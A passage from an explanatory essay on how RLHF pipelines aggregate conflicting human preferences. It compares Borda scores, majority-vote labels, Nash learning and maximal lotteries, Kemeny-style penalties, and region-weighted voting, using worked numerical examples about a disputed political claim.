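The proof uses a population like the one above. A small minority places a high value on one special answer, and a large majority slightly prefers all the others. The groups are sized so that every pair of answers splits 50–50. The comparisons therefore don't reveal which answer is special, so a method can do no better than guess.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda score's distortion is at most D(β) squared and, for large β, at least about β, which is roughly twice D(β). Nash learning achieves exactly D(β), the best worst case possible for any method. It searches for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, instead of fitting scores.

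| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit on distortion for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion rises as raters become more reliable. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that perfectly consistent choices no longer reveal how strongly a person feels. A rater who always picks the better answer makes the same choice whether the difference is enormous or tiny.

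These figures leave out the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. With the penalty, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee. RLHF's distortion grows this way when raters mostly compare answers that the starting model seldom gives. The reward model then fits those answers well but may be inaccurate on the ones the trained model has to choose between.

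These are all worst cases, and ordinary disagreements may produce much less distortion. Brodkey and colleagues tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees, with only one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28. A method that could give different groups different answers reduced it to 1.08, but a developer who wants one answer for everyone can't use that method. Results for coffee also probably don't carry over well to opinions about a border.

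Knowing which comparisons came from the same person would help more. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per rater, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under certain assumptions about the form of people's preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell the two apart. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type of user, averaging the models' scores, and relabelling the comparisons with the averages before training.

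Training directly on comparisons, without the reward models, is harder. Shirali and colleagues found a method that reaches the right result if every type of user judges every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, any method of the same general form must also discard the pairs on which types disagree. On a disputed political claim, the discarded pairs could be most of the data.

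### Averaging people's preference models

Noothigattu and colleagues developed their method for data from the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The method models each person with a preference vector, a list of the weights that person puts on features such as the age of the people at risk. An option's score is found by multiplying each of its features by the matching weight and adding the results. The method averages everyone's vectors, and the car uses the average vector.

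Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied the simplest case in which averaging could be unfair. The population consists of a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same preference vector. All vectors have the same length, so nobody gets more weight for feeling strongly. They looked only at pairs of options that the two groups rank in opposite orders, and asked how often the averaged vector gives the minority's ranking.

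Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and its share shrinks as the groups move further apart. If a minority of 30% has a vector at right angles to the majority's, the groups disagree about half of all pairs, and the minority wins about 26% of those disputes. If the angle is 150 degrees, they disagree about five pairs in six, and the minority wins only about 13%. If the vectors point in opposite directions, the minority wins none, because the opposing weights cancel out and what remains points in the majority's direction.

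The result is worse for the minority if people misreport their preferences. Whatever vector the minority reports, the majority can report one that makes the average match its own true preferences exactly. In the right-angle case, the majority only has to tilt its reported vector about 25 degrees away from the minority's to reduce the share of disputes the minority wins from 26% to zero. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing its report. Sometimes no stable outcome exists. This happens when the angle between the groups' true preferences is at least about 155 degrees for a 30% minority, or about 125 degrees for a 45% minority.

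Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members can do this without conspiring, as long as each knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Real groups aren't uniform, and their members rarely know either, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the effect.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the average would remove the two groups' incentive to lie. But the majority would then win every dispute even when everyone was honest, so the minority would be no better off.

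### Misreporting under the Borda score

Pooled comparisons create a similar incentive. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that under the Borda rule, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the five-region example, raters who want the model to affirm the claim can gain by pretending to like C least. They still choose A whenever it appears, but when they see B and C together, they choose B, the answer they actually like least. Each rater who does this lowers C's score without changing A's.

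| Share of A's supporters who misreport | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.524 | 0.400 | 0.576 | C |
| 30% | 0.524 | 0.479 | 0.497 | A |
| 100% | 0.524 | 0.662 | 0.314 | B |

A wins once about 20% of its supporters misreport. If more than about 47% do, the false votes for B make B win, and A's supporters get the denial they wanted least. The tactic therefore requires some coordination, or at least a good guess about how many others will try it. B's supporters can't use it to get their first choice, because if they pretend to like C least, A wins, which is the worst result for them.

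A paid rater who sees a few random pairs and knows nothing about the other raters has little opportunity to do any of this, and probably little reason to. The risk is greater if a developer invites the public to judge answers about a conflict and an organised group turns up. Its members could give false answers to the B–C comparisons, which would be hard to distinguish from sincere ones. They wouldn't need to fake identities or submit extra judgements.

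Switching to another rule wouldn't remove the problem altogether. An and Du cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which shows that if there are three or more options and voters may rank them in any order, every rule that doesn't use chance is open to misreporting, unless one person always decides or some option can never win.

A rule known as random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie. The developer picks one rater at random and adopts that person's preferences for everyone. Feffer and colleagues point out that a minority's chance of prevailing then equals its share of the raters. In the five-region example, the model would have a 52.4% chance of affirming the claim, a 32.4% chance of denying it and a 15.2% chance of reporting the dispute. Economists have long found the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

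## Taking a majority vote on each comparison

Training on the pooled average can produce a model that ranks C above A even when most raters prefer A. A developer who finds this unacceptable can hold a vote before training. Several raters compare the same two answers, and the majority's choice becomes the label. A 53 to 47 split therefore produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

### From votes to a ranking

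Suppose everyone in the five regions votes on every pair. A wins 52.4% of the vote against B and against C, and C wins 67.6% against B, so the reward model gets the labels A over B, A over C, and C over B. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that a reward model fitted to such labels follows Copeland's rule, which ranks each answer by the number of rivals it beats. A beats two rivals, C beats one and B beats none, so A comes first.

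The reward model still ranks answers by their average win rate in the data, as in the Borda theorem. But after a vote, every pairwise win rate is either 0 or 1, so an answer's average is the share of rivals it beats. A is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other answer by pairwise majority. Every other answer loses to it, so a Condorcet winner always has the most wins.

No finite score can give A a predicted win rate of exactly 100%. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that if all the labels for a pair agree, the Bradley–Terry penalty keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Developers therefore stop training early or add a penalty for large scores. A small penalty on the squares of the scores keeps them finite and leaves the Copeland order unchanged.

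### When one rater judges each pair

Xiao and colleagues try to explain why ordinary RLHF works well in practice although it violates most of the majority principles in voting theory. They note that developers usually pay for only one rater per comparison, because a second would double the cost. They prove that if exactly one rater judges each pair, ordinary RLHF ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists.

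This result and the Borda theorem both hold, although they seem to conflict. With one judgement per pair, every win rate in the data is 0 or 1, so averaging win rates and counting wins give the same ranking. But the theorem is about the Condorcet winner in the dataset, and the population may have a different one.

In the five-region example, the two often differ. If the developer draws a fresh rater at random for each of the three pairs, A wins both of its comparisons in about 27% of the possible datasets, B in 15% and C in 32%. In the remaining 25%, each answer wins once, so there is no Condorcet winner. If one rater judges all three pairs, that person's first choice wins, which amounts to the random dictatorship described earlier.

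A reward model also learns across prompts. Many prompts may concern the same dispute, with different people judging similar pairs of answers. In effect, the model is again trained on win rates between 0 and 1, so it again produces the Borda ranking. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of ordinary RLHF largely a side effect of the cost of raters, and they recommend majority labels for developers who can afford several raters per pair.

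### How many raters a vote needs

"Several" turns out to be far too few. Suppose that for each comparison the developer draws five raters at random from the whole population, and that each votes honestly. The chance that at least three of the five prefer A to C is

10 × 0.524³ × 0.476² + 5 × 0.524⁴ × 0.476 + 0.524⁵ = 0.326 + 0.179 + 0.040 = 0.545

So 54.5% of the labels favour A over C, barely more than the 52.4% of individual raters who do. The same calculation gives 80.4% for C over B.

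The table shows what happens if the developer collects an unlimited number of such labels, with every pair appearing equally often, and fits an unrestricted reward model to them. The last three columns give each answer's average win rate in the labels, which determines the ranking.

| Raters per comparison | Labels for A over C | Labels for C over B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | 67.6% | 0.524 | 0.400 | 0.576 |
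| 5 | 54.5% | 80.4% | 0.545 | 0.326 | 0.629 |
| 25 | 59.6% | 96.7% | 0.596 | 0.219 | 0.686 |
| 81 | 66.8% | 99.9% | 0.668 | 0.166 | 0.666 |
| 1,001 | 93.6% | 100% | 0.936 | 0.032 | 0.532 |

At first, larger panels increase C's lead. Almost all panels soon prefer C to B, because a large majority of raters do, while panel votes between A and C stay close to evenly split. Once C almost always beats B, A can overtake C only if it wins more than two thirds of its own labels. The smallest odd-sized panel for which this happens has 81 members. HelpSteer2 had three to five raters per pair, so a developer could pay five times as much for its labels and still train a model that prefers C.

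More than half of the labels still favour A over C, as the population's majority does. The Bradley–Terry fit obscures this by averaging that result with the one for C against B. A second vote among the labels would pick A even with panels of five.

Taking a majority vote on small panels can remove much of a minority's influence without reliably identifying what most raters prefer. Suppose 20% of raters prefer z to y and 80% prefer y. The minority supplies a fifth of the individual judgements but wins the vote on only 5.8% of five-person panels. Training on the panel votes instead of the individual judgements doubles the best-fitting gap between the two scores, from 1.39 to 2.79, so the trained model leans further towards y.

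### Whom the vote favours

When panels are large enough for majority voting to work, the rule favours whichever answer has a majority, however small. A needs the support of just over half of the pool to win, compared with 57.6% under the pooled average, and everyone else then gets the answer they like least. A also wins even though majorities in three of the five regions oppose it.

A majority can also win when its preference is weak. In the earlier example where B's supporters care far more than everyone else, A still wins under majority labels, even though B has more than three times A's mean utility. Majority voting discards the size of each majority, which the pooled average takes into account. When raters are inconsistent, that size is some evidence of how much they care.

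A panel of five will usually outvote a lone dissenter, whether that person misread the answer or sincerely disagrees. A vote is therefore useful if a developer is confident that the dissenting judgements are slips.

### Evidence on what the vote discards

Researchers who study labelled data raised this problem before chatbots were widespread. Chua and colleagues cite 2021 work by Prabhakaran and colleagues, who found that majority voting can under-represent some social groups and pass that bias on to models trained on the labels. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 method called jury learning, which models individual raters and recovers minority views that a majority vote loses.

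Ali and colleagues' study is the most direct comparison for language models. Each participant rated five answers on a five-point scale, and an average of 3.1 people rated each answer. The researchers built five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used each to train seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers.

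| Training set | Change in toxicity against the untuned models |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The full set's advantage of about 53% over majority voting probably doesn't come mainly from its extra ratings, because the averaged set did almost as well with only one rating per answer, the same number as the majority set. Full agreement may well have done poorly for lack of data, since it discards every answer on which raters disagreed, which was most of them.

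The voting procedure was also unusually weak. In the extended version of their paper, Ali and colleagues define the majority label as the most frequent of the five possible ratings, with ties broken at random. If three raters choose three different points on the scale, the label is one of their ratings picked at random, which probably explains why voting did hardly better than using the first rater alone. A vote between two answers can't tie if the panel has an odd number of members. The study is good evidence against having three people vote on fine-grained ratings, but weaker evidence about votes on pairs.

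The method of combining ratings made more difference than the raters' gender. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's by 0.035, while the gap between keeping every rating and taking a vote was 0.084.

Picking one winner per prompt can exaggerate an answer's lead, as it does in Chua and colleagues' Malaysian data. Three people judged three candidate answers to each prompt. When only the most accepted answer counts, the first answer wins 57 of the 107 prompts, the second 36 and the third 14. But at least two of the three people accepted the first answer on 79 prompts, the second on 80 and the third on 73. With so few people, ties must have been common. The second answer received more acceptances overall than the first, so the tie-breaking rule probably accounts for some of the first answer's lead.

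### The case for majority rule

When there are only two answers, majority rule has an unusually strong defence. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

- It gives a result for every possible set of votes, even if that result is a tie.
- It counts every voter equally.
- It treats both options alike.
- If an option is tied or ahead and a voter moves towards it, that option wins outright.

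The proof is short. If voters count equally, only the vote totals can matter. If the rule also treats the options alike, equal totals must produce a tie. One more vote then breaks the tie, and further votes for the same side can't reverse the result.

May's conditions are attractive for a disputed political claim. A developer who rejects majority rule must count some people more than others, favour one of the answers in advance, or let some votes make no difference. With two answers, voters also gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, and the pooled average gives the same winner.

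But a developer may have good reasons to reject one of the conditions of May's theorem. Treating both options alike is a mistake if one of them is false, although the jury theorem separately defends majorities as judges of fact. Counting everyone equally may also seem unfair if the answer affects some people far more than others. More basically, May's theorem covers only one pair of answers at a time, whereas a language model can write many answers to the same question. The developer therefore has to combine many two-way votes, whose results can conflict.

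### When majorities go round in a circle

The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

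A small shift in opinion would turn the five-region example into a cycle. Suppose 3% of all raters switch from ranking the answers A, C, B to ranking them B, A, C. They now want the model to deny the claim, and they would rather it affirm the claim than report the dispute, which they find evasive. A still beats C with 52.4%, and C still beats B with 64.6%, but B now beats A with 50.6%.

No reward model can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to score A above C, C above B, and B above A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) quantify the problem for Condorcet's three groups in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle should therefore add up to about 2.08, but the gaps around any cycle of scores always add up to zero.

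If the developer takes a majority vote first, each answer wins one contest, and training gives all three the same score. The labels then don't determine which answer users see. That depends on small accidents of training or on the original model's tendencies.

Cycles may be common when there are many answers. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that with only three raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. But a cycle among bad answers does no harm if some other answer beats them all. Dong and colleagues add that a reward model able to make finer distinctions between answers can expose more cycles. In their tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a model of intermediate detail often fit best.

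### Training towards a mixture of answers

One response to a cycle is to stop looking for a single winner. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the candidate answers, chosen so that no other set beats it in head-to-head votes. Write p(y) for the probability that the lottery gives answer y, and m(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. For any rival set of probabilities q, a maximal lottery satisfies:

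sum over all y and z of p(y) × q(z) × m(y, z) ≥ 0

This is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player picks an answer and the more popular one wins. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) emphasises that such an equilibrium always exists, whereas several answers may tie under Copeland's rule.

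If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it a probability of 100%. So on the original five-region ballots the model would always affirm the claim, as it would under majority labels from very large panels. On the altered ballots, the model would affirm the claim 83% of the time, deny it 14% of the time and report the dispute 3% of the time. Each of the three answers would win half its votes, on average, against an answer drawn from this lottery.

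*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning aims at a maximal lottery. Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes in two answers and predicts how many people prefer the first. Because the preference model doesn't have to give each answer a fixed score, it can represent a cycle. Training then compares the language model's answers with each other or with those of another version, and rewards the answers that win more often. The paper also shows that raters with no preference do no damage if they choose at random and the developer shuffles the order of the answers.

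Nash learning can learn from individual judgements, so it doesn't need a large panel for every label, as a vote does. In the five-region example, it picks A as long as the preference model puts A's win rate against each rival above 50%. It still takes about 1,200 randomly chosen raters, each judging A against C once, to have a 95% chance that the sample has the right majority, but the developer can spread these judgements over many similar prompts. However, an error of three percentage points in the preference model could turn a model that always affirms the claim into one that never does.

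Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from a population in which two people in five rank the colours red, green, blue and the other three rank them blue, red, green. The model trained with standard RLHF almost always answered red, while the one trained towards a maximal lottery almost always answered blue. When the simulated preferences formed Condorcet's cycle, the maximal lottery model named each colour about a third of the time, while the standard RLHF model settled on green.

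Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat red as a failure because most people's first choice is blue. But everyone ranks red first or second, while two people in five rank blue last. This is the same choice as the one between C and A. The experiment therefore confirms that the method follows the majority, but doesn't show that following the majority is the right choice here.

They also point to a more general argument for maximal lotteries. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to probabilities.

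Varied answers do no harm when the question is about a favourite colour. They are much harder to accept for a disputed political claim, because one user would read that a territory belongs to a state, the next would read that it doesn't, and neither would know that the model had in effect chosen at random. A developer could reasonably prefer almost any fixed answer to that, and in this example the model would almost never give the one answer that mentions the dispute.

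A mixture also doesn't have to favour the majority. Xiao and colleagues object that if 60% of people prefer one answer and a model always gives it, the other 40% have no influence. They would rather the model gave each answer in proportion to its support. For more complicated disagreements, they suggest approximating the target by the share of raters who put each answer first. On the original five-region ballots, that gives the same probabilities as random dictatorship, except that the model makes a new draw each time it answers. Minorities keep some influence, but users get contradictory answers even when there is no cycle.

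### Changing the penalty instead of the labels

A developer can also keep every judgement and train an ordinary reward model, but change the formula that penalises its mistakes. An and colleagues designed such a formula to follow the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements. In the original five-region example, each rater makes three pairwise judgements. The ranking A, C, B contradicts an average of 1.276 of them, C, A, B contradicts 1.324, and every other ranking contradicts more. The rule therefore picks A, C, B, which puts A first without any vote by panels.

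The standard penalty grows without limit as the reward model becomes more confident in an answer that the rater rejected. The new one levels off at 1:

| Score gap in favour of the rejected answer | Bradley–Terry penalty | Kemeny-style penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

Under the standard penalty, a dissenting judgement adds more to the total when the score gap is large, which is how C's big win over B affects C's score against A. Under the Kemeny-style penalty, each contradicted judgement adds about the same amount whatever the gap, so the total is close to a count of contradicted judgements. On the altered ballots with a cycle, this method still ranks A first, by overriding the narrow majority for B over A. A user would get one consistent answer, whereas a maximal lottery gives a mixture.

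An and colleagues offer a second penalty for Copeland's rule, but it matches the rule less closely. Their proof that training finds the majority's choice covers only one pair of answers at a time. With several answers, the penalty still gives more weight to pairs with larger majorities, whereas Copeland's rule ignores the size of a majority. At its sharpest setting, the penalty also counts contradicted judgements, as the Kemeny rule does. Both rules pick the Condorcet winner if there is one, so the difference between them matters only when there isn't.

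Another option is to reweight the Bradley–Terry penalty. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that suitable weights can make a reward model follow pairwise majorities whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking.

An and colleagues tested their penalties on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options, with one adjustable score per option and no language model. When the simulated groups disagreed, the standard penalty often failed to rank the Condorcet winner first, while the Kemeny-style penalty always ranked it first. Training a large model this way could be harder, because the Kemeny-style penalty is almost flat when the model is confidently wrong, so training makes only small corrections where the largest are needed.

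## Counting majorities region by region

Majority voting over the whole pool picks A, although majorities in three of the five regions oppose it. The regional majority rule lets those regions decide. The developer first finds the majority view in each region where it offers the model, then adds up the regions' weighted votes. Many federations and international bodies vote in a similar way. In US presidential elections, nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there.

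### How the popular majority can lose

With equal weights, the five regions vote like this:

| Pair | Regions 1 and 2 | Regions 3, 4 and 5 | Regional vote | Vote of all people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A, 80–20 | B, 66–34 | B, 3–2 | A, 52.4–47.6 |
| A against C | A, 80–20 | C, 66–34 | C, 3–2 | A, 52.4–47.6 |
| B against C | C, 100–0 | B, 54–46 | B, 3–2 | C, 67.6–32.4 |

The regional vote ranks the answers B, C, A, the reverse of the ranking by pairwise majority. More than two thirds of all people prefer a report of the dispute to a denial. The denial still wins the regional vote because its supporters have small majorities in three of the five regions, and its opponents' extra votes in the other two don't affect the result.

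The winning side can be smaller still. Suppose there are two options and k regions with equal populations, where k is odd. An option needs (k + 1)/2 of the regions and just over half the people in each, so it can win with just over this share of the population:

(1/2) × (k + 1) / (2k) = (k + 1) / (4k)

With five regions the share is 30%, with 51 it is 25.5%, and it approaches 25% as the number of regions grows, so just over a quarter of the population can decide the result if those people live in the right regions. If there are three answers and each region counts only first choices, the limit is about one ninth, because just over a third of the people in just over a third of the regions may be enough.

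Real elections also produce reversals, though milder ones. *The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) cites the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016. In 2016 Hillary Clinton won 48.2% of the vote but lost to Donald Trump, who won 46.1%.

They also calculate how much value a regional vote can lose. In their model, each person divides one point among m answers according to how much each is worth to them. Each region picks the answer with the highest local total, calculated from these exact values. This method would find the best answer if everyone were in a single pool. With k equal regions, though, the best answer can be worth up to 1 + mk/2 times as much as the winner, or 26 times as much for ten answers and five regions.

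In one such case, people in region 1 value all ten answers equally, at 0.1 each, and the region narrowly picks answer 1. Everyone in region 2 gives answer 2 the full point. In each of the other three regions, people value answer 2 at almost 0.5 but slightly prefer some other answer, a different one in each region. Five answers win one region each, and an arbitrary tie-break picks answer 1. The regional averages for answer 2 add up to about 2.6, compared with 0.1 for answer 1. This outcome requires a five-way tie and an unlucky tie-break, so it is a warning about close regional votes, not a forecast.

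### Choosing the regions' weights

Countries differ enormously in size, so equal weights seem less natural for them than for regions with equal populations. In a second invented case, one region has 900 million people, 60% of whom affirm a claim. Each of four other regions has 100 million people, 45% of whom affirm it. Altogether, 720 million of the 1,300 million people, or 55.4%, affirm the claim.

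| Weights | Large region | Each small region | Result | Smallest share of people that can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | Reject, 4–1 | 12% |
| Square root of population in millions | 30 | 10 | Reject, 40–30 | 15% |
| Population in millions | 900 | 100 | Affirm, 900–400 | 35% |

Weighting regions by population gives the same answer here as the popular majority, but the large region holds 69% of the total weight and settles every question alone. Everyone in the other four regions could reject the claim without changing the result. In a direct vote of all 1,300 million people, the claim would fail if support in the small regions dropped below 27.5%. Weighting regions by population therefore protects small countries less than a direct vote does.

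With square-root weights, the large region wins if any one of the others joins it. With equal weights it needs two allies.

A developer could also weight regions by their number of users, but the model's answer would then depend on sales. Suppose 20% of people in the large region use the model, compared with 60% elsewhere. The large region then has a weight of 180 and the others have a combined weight of 240, so the model rejects the claim. If usage in the large region rises to 30%, its weight becomes 270 and the model affirms the claim, even though nobody has changed their mind.

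Existing institutions mostly compromise between giving regions equal votes and giving them votes in proportion to population. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, report that California has about 11.9% of the American population but 10.2% of the electoral votes for president, while Wyoming has 0.2% of the population and 0.6% of the electoral votes. In the European Union's Council of Ministers, the old voting weights were roughly proportional to the square root of population. Germany had 16.3% of the population and 8.4% of the votes, while Malta had 0.1% of the population and 0.8% of the votes.

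### Penrose's argument for square roots

Square-root weights may look like a way of splitting the difference, but they have a mathematical justification. The statistician Lionel Penrose published it in 1946, when the United Nations was new. Penrose wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the outcome. The argument goes as follows:

1. A voter decides the region's vote only if everyone else in the region splits evenly. If N people vote independently, each like the toss of a fair coin, the chance of this is about √(2/(πN)).
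2. That comes to about 1 in 12,500 in a region of 100 million people and 1 in 37,600 in a region of 900 million. A region with nine times as many people gives each of them a third of the chance, not a ninth.
3. To make up for this, the larger region should be three times as likely to decide the vote between regions. Weights proportional to the square root of population are meant to achieve that.

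With only five regions, these weights miss the target. If the regions also vote like coin tosses, the large region decides the outcome unless the other four all agree, so it decides with probability 7/8. A small region decides with probability 1/8. The ratio is seven instead of three, so each person in the large region has more than twice as much influence as a person elsewhere. Equal weights give people in the large region too little influence, a third as much each as everyone else. Under simple majority voting, no set of weights gives everyone exactly equal influence here.

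*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2012) corrects most of this error by raising the winning threshold. For M regions, it recommends a threshold of about 1/2 + 1/√(πM) of the total weight. For the EU with 27 members, the best threshold was about 61.5%. But when the threshold is above one half, both sides can fall short of it. A council can then keep the existing law, but a language model still has to answer its user.

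The same difficulty arises with the EU's double majority, which requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. In the second example, neither the claim nor its denial would pass, because only one region in five accepts the claim and the regions that reject it hold only 31% of the population. In the original example, the denial has 60% of the regions but fails because it has only 60% of the population. A developer who adopted such thresholds would need a fallback answer, such as a report of the dispute, and might end up using it most of the time.

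### When people in a region think alike

Penrose's argument depends on people voting independently of one another. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2018) shows why this matters by starting from a different aim, which is to find the weights that keep the regional vote as close as possible, on average, to the popular vote. No weights can guarantee that the two agree on every question. If regions vote independently of each other, the best weight for a region is its expected margin, the average number of people by which its majority outnumbers its minority. A region that splits 51–49 casts its full vote, even though its majority leads by only 2% of its voters.

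If people in a region of N voters vote like coin tosses, the expected margin is about √(2N/π), which again leads to square-root weights. In a region of 100 million, that margin is about 8,000 votes, or less than 0.01% of the population. Real disagreements produce much larger margins. In the second example, each small region has a margin of 10 million. Even a shared mood that moved support from 50% to just 50.5% would produce a margin of a million votes, and that margin would grow in proportion to the population. Shared opinion within regions therefore brings the best weights closer to being proportional to population.

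Kirsch and Langner use one model from the physics of magnets, in which voters tend to copy one another. When this tendency is weak, the best weight is still the square root of population, but above a critical strength, weights should be proportional to population. If people also share opinions across borders, any weights do about equally well in very large populations, because the regions mostly vote the same way. In *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*, Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth (2025) describe how to estimate the strength of this copying from past votes, which a developer with enough regional judgements could try.

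Życzkowski and Słomczyński answer that dependence that varies between questions is hard to model, and that independence is a reasonable starting point for a lasting constitution. They illustrate the danger of population weights with a vote in which Malta votes yes, Italy votes yes by 30 million to 29 million, and all 43 million Spaniards vote no. Italy then counts as 59 million in favour, and the proposal passes with the support of about 30% of the people. But the proposal would also pass under square-root weights, because Italy would outweigh Spain by 7.7 to 6.6 even without Malta. The problem in this example is that Italy's minority is ignored, and no fixed weights would solve it.

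Grimmett (2018), in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, is more cautious and calls the square-root laws fragile. If every level of support from 0% to 100% is equally likely, a voter's chance of being decisive is 1/N instead of about 1/√N. If support is always either one third or two thirds, the chance shrinks exponentially as N grows. Grimmett offers no better rule and regards the choice of weights as partly political.

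Influence proportional to population also doesn't require weights proportional to population. In *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018) measure a region's influence by its Shapley value. If regions join a coalition one at a time in random order, a region's Shapley value is the chance that it brings the coalition to a majority. They argue that this value should match the region's population share whenever voters in large regions share opinions to some extent and the question has many possible answers along a scale. In the second example, the large region has 69% of the population and a Shapley value of 100% under population weights, 60% under square-root weights and 20% under equal weights. The square-root weights therefore come closest to its population share, though not for Penrose's reason.

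These theories address a problem that a developer can avoid. In a council, each delegate casts one undivided vote, which leaves out the minority in the delegate's region, and the weights have to compensate for that. A developer has every rater's individual judgement, so it can count people directly if it wants to follow the popular majority or give everyone equal influence. Counting by region makes sense only if regions are entitled to a say as regions.

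### Regional votes as a training target

To turn the rule into training data, a developer could have raters in every region judge the same pair of answers. The developer would take the majority in each region, add up the weighted regional votes, and record only the winning answer as the label. Training would then proceed as with ordinary majority labels. On the five-region ballots, B would come first because it wins both of its comparisons.

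Alternatively, the developer could train one reward model per region on that region's comparisons. Whenever the language model wrote two new answers, each regional model would vote for the one it scored higher, and the weighted majority would decide which answer to reinforce. Because each vote depends only on which score is higher, a region whose raters agree strongly gets no extra influence. However, a regional reward model trained on individual comparisons ranks answers by their Borda score within the region, and this ranking may differ from the local majority's choice. In regions 3 to 5 the two agree. B has a Borda score of 0.60, C 0.56 and A 0.34.

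No published pipeline appears to train a language model on region-by-region majorities, although companies may have unpublished ones. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) uses a similar two-step count, in which each group of voters counts as a single voter, but it ranks AI benchmark results and doesn't train a model.

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method closest to regional voting, FedBiscuit, which keeps raters' data on their own devices. It divides raters into three or five clusters of equal size and trains a model for each cluster to pick the better of two answers. The answer that most of these models pick becomes the training label. FedBiscuit groups raters by similar preferences rather than by where they live, so one country's raters can be split across several clusters.

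The experiments give little reason to expect voting to produce better answers. In summarising posts, a single selector trained on everyone's data usually beat the vote. Wu and colleagues suggest that the raters for this task disagreed too little for voting to help, since they had met regularly to reach a consensus. On question answering, the vote sometimes did better and sometimes worse. AI judges assessed the quality of the answers in both tasks, so the results don't show whether each cluster got answers it liked.

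In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) keep countries separate but don't count votes. They predict each country's opinions from international surveys and combine the resulting scores, for instance by taking the average or the minimum. *APPA* (2026), by the same researchers, includes a model trained on the most frequent response "across all groups", which could mean countries or people. This training lowered one small model's match with countries' rankings of the survey answers from 0.461 to 0.339 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model was Gemma 2 2B. This result is a reason for caution about training on a single winning answer, but it doesn't test the regional rule.

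### How many raters each region needs

A regional vote is expensive because the developer has to get the majority right in every close region. To identify a majority of share p with 95% probability, a region needs about this many randomly chosen raters:

n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

For the 54% who prefer B to C in regions 3 to 5, n is about 420 raters per region for that one comparison. A developer who doesn't know in advance which regions are close would need about 2,100 raters across all five. But about 20 raters drawn from the whole population would be enough to find that most people prefer C to B, because that majority is much larger.

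Even 420 raters per region don't make the final label 95% reliable. Regions 1 and 2 always vote for C, so B wins only if the other three panels all match their own region's majority.

| Raters per region | Chance that one panel finds the 54% majority | Chance that B wins the label against C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 19% |
| 25 | 66% | 28% |
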